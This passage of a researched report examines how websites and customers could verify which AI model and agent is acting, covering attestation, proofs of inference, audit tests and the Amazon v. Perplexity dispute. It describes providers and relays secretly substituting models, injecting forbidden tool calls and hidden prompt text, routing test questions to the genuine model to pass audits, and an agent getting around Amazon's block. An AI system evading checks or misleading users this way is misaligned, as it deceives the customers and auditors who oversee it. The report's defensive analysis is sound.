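But the weights alone don't determine how the assistant behaves. Company A adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before Alice's request) and software that decides which web pages and tools the model can use. If the prompt told the model to favour a reseller that pays Company A a commission, the hash of the weights would be the same. Otsuka and colleagues similarly count two deployments of the same weights as one model, even if the deployments behave differently.

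| What the evidence identifies | What the rail company could conclude | What could still vary |
|---|---|---|
| The name M-Large | Laboratory M sells the model | The weights, their precision, the prompt |
| The exact weights | Published tests of these weights apply | Company A's instructions and tools |
| Weights, system prompt and software | The assistant ran in a setup that somebody could have inspected | The web pages it read, and chance in the model's choice of words |

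*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other changes a provider can make without the customer noticing. The provider can skip some of the model's layers, shorten the text the model takes into account, reduce the reasoning it does before answering, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier question.

A more complete identification is also harder to use. If Company A edits its system prompt every week, the hash of the whole setup changes every week, and someone has to examine each version before a railway can learn anything from its hash.

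### The provider's word

A model's response usually comes with a field naming the model. This adds no overhead and works for a model of any size, but it is only as reliable as whoever fills in the field. The same is true of agent credentials that list a model. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

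A signature would help if requests and answers passed through a third company. Many developers reach models through relays, which resell several laboratories' models through one account. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies relays that can read and change everything that passes through them, including the field with the model's name. If M signed each answer together with a fingerprint of the request, a relay couldn't pass off another model's answer as M's.

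That signature would not verify M itself. Song objects that such a receipt comes from the company the customer suspects. Providers have a motive to substitute smaller or quantized versions, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points to the high cost of serving large models and the pressure to answer quickly. A laboratory with a reputation to protect has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, so its claim is more credible, but it is still not proof.

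### Remote attestation from a protected chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates running code, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read or alter it. The chip can also report what it loaded. If M ran its model this way, a client such as Company A's software could check it roughly as follows:

1. The chip maker gives each chip a private key and certifies the matching public key.
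2. When the environment starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
3. The software inside generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key inside the environment.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, a fingerprint of the new public key, and a one-time challenge from the client.
5. The client checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with a published value.
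6. The client then encrypts its requests to the new key, or uses it to check the signature on each answer.

The last two steps tie the answers to the measured software. Without a key that stays inside the environment, M could show a report from one machine and answer from another.

The measurement normally covers the software but not the weights, which are in a separate and much larger file. The software therefore has to hash the weights when it loads them, and either add the hash to the report or refuse any file whose hash doesn't match the expected one. If nobody checks that it does this, M could run the approved software with a smaller model. Somebody also has to read the source code, build it, and confirm that the result has the published hash. Otherwise the client knows only that an unfamiliar program ran unaltered.

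The method slows models only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that protection reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, by 4% to 8%, and less for larger workloads. On Intel processors, it reduced the throughput of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) by under 10%.

The client has to trust the chip maker's keys, its firmware and its defences against leaks. Song adds that this ties a provider to particular GPUs and leaves out Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. The point about Google seems too strong, because in November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, a protected service that runs on its own chips.

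#### Whom the attestation reaches

The best-known deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request only to servers whose signed measurements match software that Apple has entered in a public log. Apple also publishes the software images for outside researchers to inspect. Apple built the system to keep requests private, so its guarantees mainly cover how the servers handle the user's data, and only secondarily which model answers. In 2025, Meta described a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp.

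In these systems, the user's device receives the evidence. Some smaller companies, such as Tinfoil, run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in protected environments and sell developers access to them. In that case, the developer receives the evidence. A railway that later gets an order from the user's phone or the developer's agent does not receive the evidence.

#### Attacks with physical access

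In 2025 several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham bypassed safeguards in Intel and AMD processors with a device costing about 50 dollars, placed between the processor and its memory. TEE.fail, an attack published in October by a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm Synkhronix, extracted Intel attestation keys from servers with newer memory, using equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. An attacker with such a key can sign a convincing report about software that never ran in a protected environment. The attack also undermined attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the processor beside them.

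Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside the protection they promise, and AMD said it planned no fix. That is a fair answer to a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders, but it is less reassuring for model attestation, because the party under suspicion may own the data centre. If M runs its own data centre, the client has to trust M not to open the machines. The evidence is stronger if M rents them from a cloud company that doesn't share its motive.

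### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. M first publishes a commitment to one set of weights without revealing them. For each answer, M then computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the given prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

Proof systems work with integers, but models normally run on floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds at each step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the result depends on the program, the number of requests handled together and the order of additions, and that one different word changes all the words after it. Proof systems therefore define an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result, and prove the computation of that version instead.

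The first systems for language models were slow. zkLLM, from 2024, took under fifteen minutes to prove one inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that gives a proving time of 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. Two systems published in the autumn of 2026 are far faster. Anthropic and collaborators built FlashProve, described in Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and Solberg built Sable. The zkLLM figures below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

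| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion work on each token | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

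These figures are for a single GPU. The proofs still take far more computation than the answers. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the ordinary computation per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Solberg puts Sable's at 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. That would be acceptable for a single answer used in buying a 95-euro ticket. An assistant that reads a dozen web pages before choosing a seat may need many such answers, with far more text in each.

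FlashProve also proves its requests in batches of 24, according to Solberg. At 111 tokens per second, a full batch would take nearly four minutes, so a proof might arrive after someone else had bought the seat.

#### What the proofs cover

According to Solberg's comparison of the two systems, a FlashProve proof by default checks one token, the model's most probable next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices by which models usually pick their words, and a reply that somebody has cut short passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops.

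The tradeoff is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one leaks a little about the model's weights. After about 19,000 proofs, an observer could reconstruct the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to them covers only about 16 million requests.

Using integers also reduces accuracy. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the floating-point version on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. The practical loss is smaller, since integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a test of general knowledge and a test of school mathematics. But a provider that normally serves the floating-point version has to switch to the integer version for the proof to cover what customers receive.

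Song considers this the main defect of full proofs and instead checks random samples of the ordinary floating-point computation, allowing for rounding. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, affect much more than half of it. Proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of another sampling method on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster method, with a check that takes about 12 milliseconds, but it relies on the assumption that different models leave distinguishable traces instead of a cryptographic guarantee.

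#### From the commitment to the name

Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed weights ran. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and, in Sable's scheme, recompute the commitment. With a closed model, only M can link the commitment to the name M-Large. If M had committed to a cheaper model from the start, its proofs would still pass.

The proof is more useful for showing that the model stays the same. Pogorelec mentions outside evaluators, who currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. If M had to use the same commitment for the evaluators and for Company A, the evaluators' results would apply to Alice's assistant, whatever M called the model.

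Model attestation also still requires trust in the software. FlashProve includes a soundness proof of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

### Testing the answers

A customer can also test which model is running by examining its answers, without the provider's help. The simplest method is to ask questions that different models answer in characteristic ways, and compare the replies with those from the official service. A more general method is to compare how often certain kinds of text occur across many replies.

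Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used questions and ordinary benchmarks to examine "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular services, where each endpoint is an address that offers one model. Eleven failed the identity test, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

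In November 2026 Wu and colleagues published a test of 20 relays offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions near the edge of the official model's knowledge, which it gets right and cheaper models tend to miss. Answers differed detectably from the official ones at 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and at 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few relays, chance could explain this difference (p = 0.07).

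Neither study sampled its services at random, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. Wu and colleagues point out that changed instructions, different settings or stored answers could cause a difference even without a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match as support for a model's identity, not proof. When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on 35 pairs of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven pairs gained or lost a flag.

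Some of the other findings matter more for agents. Four relays returned tool calls, which are instructions for the agent's software to do something, although the request had forbidden them. These calls appeared only in the first round. If Company A's software had carried out such a call without checking, the assistant might have acted on an instruction that M's model never gave. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request. They could have added hidden text to the prompt or inflated the counts.

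#### How well the tests work

A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model in only a tenth of its answers. A good test has to detect this without flagging an honest provider that runs the model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) studied this problem using 143,955 responses from real services. Its test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings.

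*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested complete model substitution with 80 queries and flagged it 78% of the time. It also flagged the original model 8% of the time when only the temperature, a setting for how random its answers are, had changed slightly. It could tell apart two services that offered the same model at different precision, perfectly in one case and only somewhat better than chance in another. Different companies ran the services, so something besides precision may have distinguished them. A difference in precision might not matter to a customer who cares only about the product name, but it would matter to one who wants the exact weights.

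A dishonest provider could also defeat tests based on special questions by recognising the questions and sending only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* describes.

#### Recomputing an answer

Someone with a model's weights can check whether it produced an answer by running it again and comparing the results. Each check takes about as much computation as the original answer, but the checker can limit the total by sampling a few answers. In one scheme, TOPLOC, the provider sends fingerprints of the model's internal values, and the checker compares them with its own, allowing for small rounding differences.

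Song notes that such a checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed (the number that determines the computer's random choices), and that customers of a closed model never have these. Another approach lets several parties run the computation and settles disagreements step by step, but at least one of them must be honest and have the model.

Tests and recomputation were designed for a customer who can send questions or see the answers. But the rail company receives only an order for one seat, and it can't send M-Large questions through the assistant. An audit that found M reliable last month would not show which model chose Alice's train.

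### What reaches the website

| Evidence | What the checker has to trust | Extra cost | Shown on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's word | The provider, and any relay in between | Almost none | Any model |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, the people with access to the machine, and whoever reviewed the software | 4% to 8% of an H100's throughput | Models of up to 70 billion parameters on Intel processors |
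| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography, the proof software, and the link from commitment to name | 41 to 94 times the inference | 32 billion parameters (Sable), 400 billion (FlashProve) |
| Tests of answers | That the provider treats test questions like any others | 80 queries in one audit | Closed models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Recomputation | The checker's own copy of the weights | About one more run per answer | Any model that the checker can run |

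None of the protocols now in use between agents and websites carries the second, third or fifth kind of evidence. Web Bot Auth, OAuth access tokens, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules and the AP2 mandates don't have a standard field for the model's name. An issuer could add a claim about the model to a verifiable credential, but the railway would have to trust that the claim was true.

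The IETF does have a general framework for remote attestation, RATS, published in 2023. In RATS, an attester such as M's server produces evidence, and a specialist called the verifier compares it with reference values and issues a result. A relying party, here the rail company, then acts on the result. The attester can collect the result first and show it like a passport, or the relying party can send the evidence to the verifier for a background check. The rail company could use either method without understanding chips, if it trusted the verifier.

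So far the IETF's work on agents makes only limited use of this framework. AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues, allows hardware evidence about an agent but requires no particular kind of evidence, and Company A's own assurance can count. The auditing architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz can use RATS evidence to show where an audit record came from. An individual draft from 2025 comes closest to what the rail company would need. It proposes an attestation token for AI agents with a field for a hash of the model, but websites don't rely on it.

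#### Why forwarding a proof would not be enough

Suppose M gave Company A a proof with every answer. Company A could forward it to the rail company, but the systems by Song and Solberg require the checker to know the prompt. The rail company would then see Alice's request in her own words, along with whatever else the assistant had given the model, such as her calendar or a competitor's fares. It might also see her limit of 120 euros, which AP2 is designed to hide from the seller.

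The proof would also cover only the model's answer, not the order that Company A's software sends. The software could ask M-Large for advice, obtain a valid proof and then buy a different ticket. It could also ask ten times and keep the answer Company A preferred. The rail company would have to compare the model's text with the order, and even then it would not know about the other nine answers.

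Proving which model ran is a lot of trouble for little benefit when the purchase is a 95-euro ticket. A spending limit that the wallet company enforces works whichever model placed the order. Evidence about the model is more useful to Company A, which could use it to check its supplier, and to an auditor investigating why thousands of assistants made the same mistake.

#### Why providers don't disclose the exact version

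Laboratories may be unwilling to supply the evidence anyway. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. Song assumes that a provider also wants to hide the number format, the system prompt and the model's private reasoning, and tries to design proofs that reveal none of these. Providers probably also want to be free to change how they serve a model from hour to hour without explaining each change.

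Company A has its own reasons not to disclose its model. Naming its supplier helps competitors. It may also help attackers, because someone who knows the exact model can test planted text against it before publishing. Louck and colleagues found large differences even between versions of Google's models, so knowing the version is useful to dishonest sellers as well as honest ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs resolve part of this conflict because the commitment need not reveal the weights. But the checker needs the commitment to stay the same from one request to the next. In Song's design, anyone watching the commitment can see when the provider updates the model, though not what changed.

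## Amazon v. Perplexity: why an agent or a site may refuse to take part

Some operators would rather not tell a website that an agent is using it. The best-documented dispute over this is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, can shop for its user. Amazon wants to know when software is acting in a customer's account, while Perplexity argues that the customer is the one shopping.

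### The agent that looked like Chrome

The dispute began with an earlier product. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) objected that this broke the terms of Amazon's Prime membership and could make it hard for customers to return goods. Perplexity agreed to stop.

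Perplexity's Comet browser is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and has an assistant that can click and type inside the user's own accounts. Amazon noticed the assistant in early August 2025 and told Perplexity that agents must identify themselves. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that a Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August and says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

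In the first arrangement, orders went through Perplexity's account, which hid the customer, whereas they now go through the customer's account and Perplexity is hidden. A delegation token would have named both the customer and Perplexity.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon mainly accuses Perplexity of computer fraud, for not disclosing when its assistant, Comet, was shopping for a real person. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon calls this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also argues that criminals could hijack Comet to steal customers' data, and that Comet deprives customers of a shopping experience Amazon has spent decades refining.

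Perplexity replied that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", meaning a right to have an assistant (Customer Experience Dive).

Perplexity's use of Chrome's name is weaker evidence of deceit than it seems. Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla, explains in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* that many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the name of a dominant one. Vivaldi and Brave, two other browsers built on Chromium, also use Chrome's name much of the time. The August update is harder to explain this way, if Amazon's account of it is right.

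### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In an earlier case, the company Power Ventures lost in court after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop, but it carried on. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, barred its agents from Amazon's systems, and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused her order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

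On 4 August 2026 the appeals court threw the injunction out. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how the hacking law applies to AI agents. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the reasoning:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person.
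2. Comet's assistant is a tool and not a person.
3. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.
4. To access a computer means to enter it, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not entry.
5. The person who enters Amazon's computers is therefore the user, with the assistant's help.

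The California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon had argued that the user cannot be acting alone, because the assistant stops working without a connection to Perplexity. Rescorla answers in Educated Guesswork that the assistant needs this connection only because of where Perplexity chose to run its model. Perplexity could ship a smaller model inside the browser, and the assistant would then work without the connection, though he doubts that Amazon would like that any better.

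His own view is more complicated than the court's, because traffic from Alice's computer may not be traffic she directed. A browser maker could send the assistant its own commands, unrelated to anything she asked for, and her browser would carry them out with her login. Nobody in the case has accused Perplexity of doing this, but a site can't rule it out from the requests.

Amazon asked for a rehearing and, according to MLex (2026), argued that the decision weakens website owners' ability to set the terms on which agents enter their systems. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports that the ruling covers only the facts then before the court and does not settle liability under other laws. An agent in a cloud browser contacts the site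 from its operator's machines, so a court could decide a case about such an agent differently.

The case is now back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes the complaint as based on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. The ruling depended on a particular account of how those servers work, so new evidence about them could matter a great deal.

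### Why software in Alice's browser looks like Alice

Suppose Alice uses an assistant built into her browser to buy the train ticket. When she signed in to the rail company's site, the site gave her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the site recognises her. The assistant works in the same browser, so its requests carry the same cookie. Neither Alice nor the model that chooses the clicks needs to see the cookie.

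| What the rail company receives | Alice clicks | The assistant clicks in her browser | The assistant works in Company A's cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Her home connection | Her home connection | A cloud provider |
| Login cookie | Hers | Hers | Hers, if she signed in there |
| Signature | None | None | Company A's, if it signs |
| Pace and pattern of clicks | A person's | Possibly a machine's | Possibly a machine's |

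Only the last row separates the first two cases, and it is unreliable. Loosemore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

A missing signature is no evidence about the sender either, because signing under Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and Meunier and Major advise agents that want to stay unidentified to use some other protocol. A site may refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. But ordinary browsers don't sign under this protocol, so if the rail company did that to every unsigned visitor, it would turn away nearly all its human customers.

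### Reasons to stay unidentified

An operator that identifies its agent makes it easier for sites to block. Kaba demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agents and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do. If every request from Comet's assistant carried a signature, Amazon could block it with one rule. A site can also charge an agent it recognises. Rijo reports that Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on 1 July 2025, the same day it began testing a service that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

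An operator benefits from signing its agent's requests to sites that welcome the agent. The signature can get the agent past bot filters, and it helps the site distinguish the real agent from password thieves using its name. Operators may therefore do best to sign only for these sites, which would give hostile sites no new information.

A site may keep agents out to protect its advertising. The rail company, for example, might advertise hotels and travel insurance beside its tickets, and Alice's assistant would ignore both. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's accusation that Amazon keeps agents out because it wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. The Educated Guesswork post points out that sellers pay Amazon to place sponsored products high in search results, and an agent can skip them.

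Amazon says it objects to Comet for its customers' sake. Kaba said that Comet may not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way, which can save time and packages. Some shoppers do lose out as a result, but they chose Comet over Amazon's own pages and can go back. Protecting advertising revenue seems at least as strong a motive, though nothing public shows how much Amazon would lose.

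Alice may want an errand to go the same way whether she or her software does it. If the rail company knew that an assistant was asking, it could show fewer offers or refuse. Rescorla's larger worry is that Amazon's argument doesn't depend on AI, so a site could forbid ad blockers in its terms and then sue a browser maker whose product blocks ads. He counts assistive technology among the tools people can now use without a site's permission. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union asked the appeals court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

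Perplexity likened its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon likens shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent. A delivery app is a business that operates between a customer and a restaurant, while a browser is a program the customer runs. Comet's assistant has features of both, and the court didn't choose between the two comparisons.

#### Muse

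The same dispute arose over Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon began to block it on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon objected that Meta never announced Muse would enter the store, that the agent doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage. Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block.

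Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, so a site can sometimes identify an agent that doesn't sign its requests. About three weeks later, a security researcher noticed that some of Muse's requests were now signed. No public evidence connects the two events.

Muse's users saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". This follows the logic of the August ruling. If Alice is the one who enters the site, she is also the one who has broken its terms, and the site's easiest remedy is against her account.

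### Figures on fake and signed agents

The clearest public figures on impostors still come from the security vendor Cequence. In its counts for one week of October 2026, password thieves posing as a popular agent made roughly three in five visits, and genuine agents made the rest. But all the fake traffic came from one attack on one site, and Cequence sells protection against such attacks, so the figures are a poor guide to the web in general.

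There are descriptions of signed traffic but no comparable percentage. Google and Meta sign only some of their agents' requests. Rijo puts machines at 57.4% of web requests in September 2026, but that includes search crawlers and every other kind of bot. Even a company that sees much of the web's traffic would struggle to calculate the signed share of agent traffic, because it would have to count agents like Comet's, whose requests look like their users' own.

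### Who decides which agents get in?

Critics of Web Bot Auth fear that registries and the large firms that filter traffic will decide which agents may use the web. Most sites leave signature checks to one of these firms. A developer working alone who never registered with Cloudflare could sign every request correctly and still be unrecognized by every site that relies on Cloudflare's list. Cloudflare also sells the service that charges crawlers, so it is not neutral.

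Cloudflare's answer is that nobody should hold the only list. It published a registry format for this purpose in October 2025 with Amazon's AgentCore service.

The protocol's design partly supports this answer. A registry of this kind lists addresses, and each site fetches the keys from those addresses itself. Meunier and Major also forbid verifiers to link a key to an address based on a list alone. A registry can therefore omit an agent, but it cannot make one agent pass for another, and any site can check the signature of an unlisted agent.

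None of this requires a site to look beyond the list it was given. A shop owner who turns on a firm's bot protection and never changes the settings has in practice let that firm decide which agents to admit. The objection therefore seems right about convenience, but wrong if it means that the cryptography requires a gatekeeper. Amazon did not need a registry to shut out Muse, since a large enough store can control access itself.

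### What public bodies ask for

US government agencies mostly want agents to be identifiable, and so far they are concentrating on agents inside organisations. In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked companies how they use agents and what risks worry them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's premise is that agents should be treated as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials.

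NIST plans to use more than 600 formal responses to shape a project that will demonstrate how to identify agents and authorize what they do, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a NIST talk scheduled for 10 November. Enterprise Security Tech describes similar guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, in which every agent has a distinct identity and narrow privileges.

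In August, the NIST identity specialists wrote that they want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. They object to agents that run on a person's own computer under that person's account, because such an agent impersonates the user and can do whatever the user can. Comet's assistant is close to this pattern, which the specialists advise against even though it probably doesn't break the hacking laws.

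They have less to offer consumers. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to issue authenticators to agents and bind them to a user's identity, but the specialists say that work is in its early phases. Until something like it exists, a request from Alice's browser will contain little that the rail company could use to tell whether she or her assistant sent it.

### Limiting the action instead

A service can also set limits on an action that apply to whoever performs it. Loosemore recommends two such limits, spending caps and fresh confirmations, along with a receipt and a way to undo the action.

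The rail company could apply such rules without asking who is clicking. It might let any logged-in customer buy a 95-euro ticket, ask for confirmation of a 900-euro order or a refund to a new bank account, and allow free cancellation for an hour. These rules would also help if someone stole a customer's password. Payment mandates let Alice's wallet company enforce a similar spending cap.

The confirmation has to reach Alice, not her assistant. If it appears as a button on the page, an assistant in her browser can press it. A code sent by email is little better if the assistant reads her email. The request should go to a device that the assistant doesn't control and should name the amount and the payee, so she can see what she is approving.

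People who are asked for approval too often may give it just to stop the requests. The NIST specialists compare this risk to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. A record of consent obtained that way proves very little, so the rail company would do better to ask only about orders that are expensive or hard to reverse.

Limits of this kind would address part of Amazon's complaint by reducing the harm from a hijacked assistant that tries to buy an iPad for a thief. They would not address the effect on Amazon's advertising, or Amazon's objection that an agent's maker stores customers' credentials.

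They are also weak against volume, because each request may be within the rules. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People had a right to object, so a cap or an extra confirmation would have been the wrong remedy. The municipality needed a faster way to handle objections. Loosemore is also unsure whether methods that work for payments will also work for benefits, health and housing, where a mistake can be much harder to undo than a train ticket purchase.
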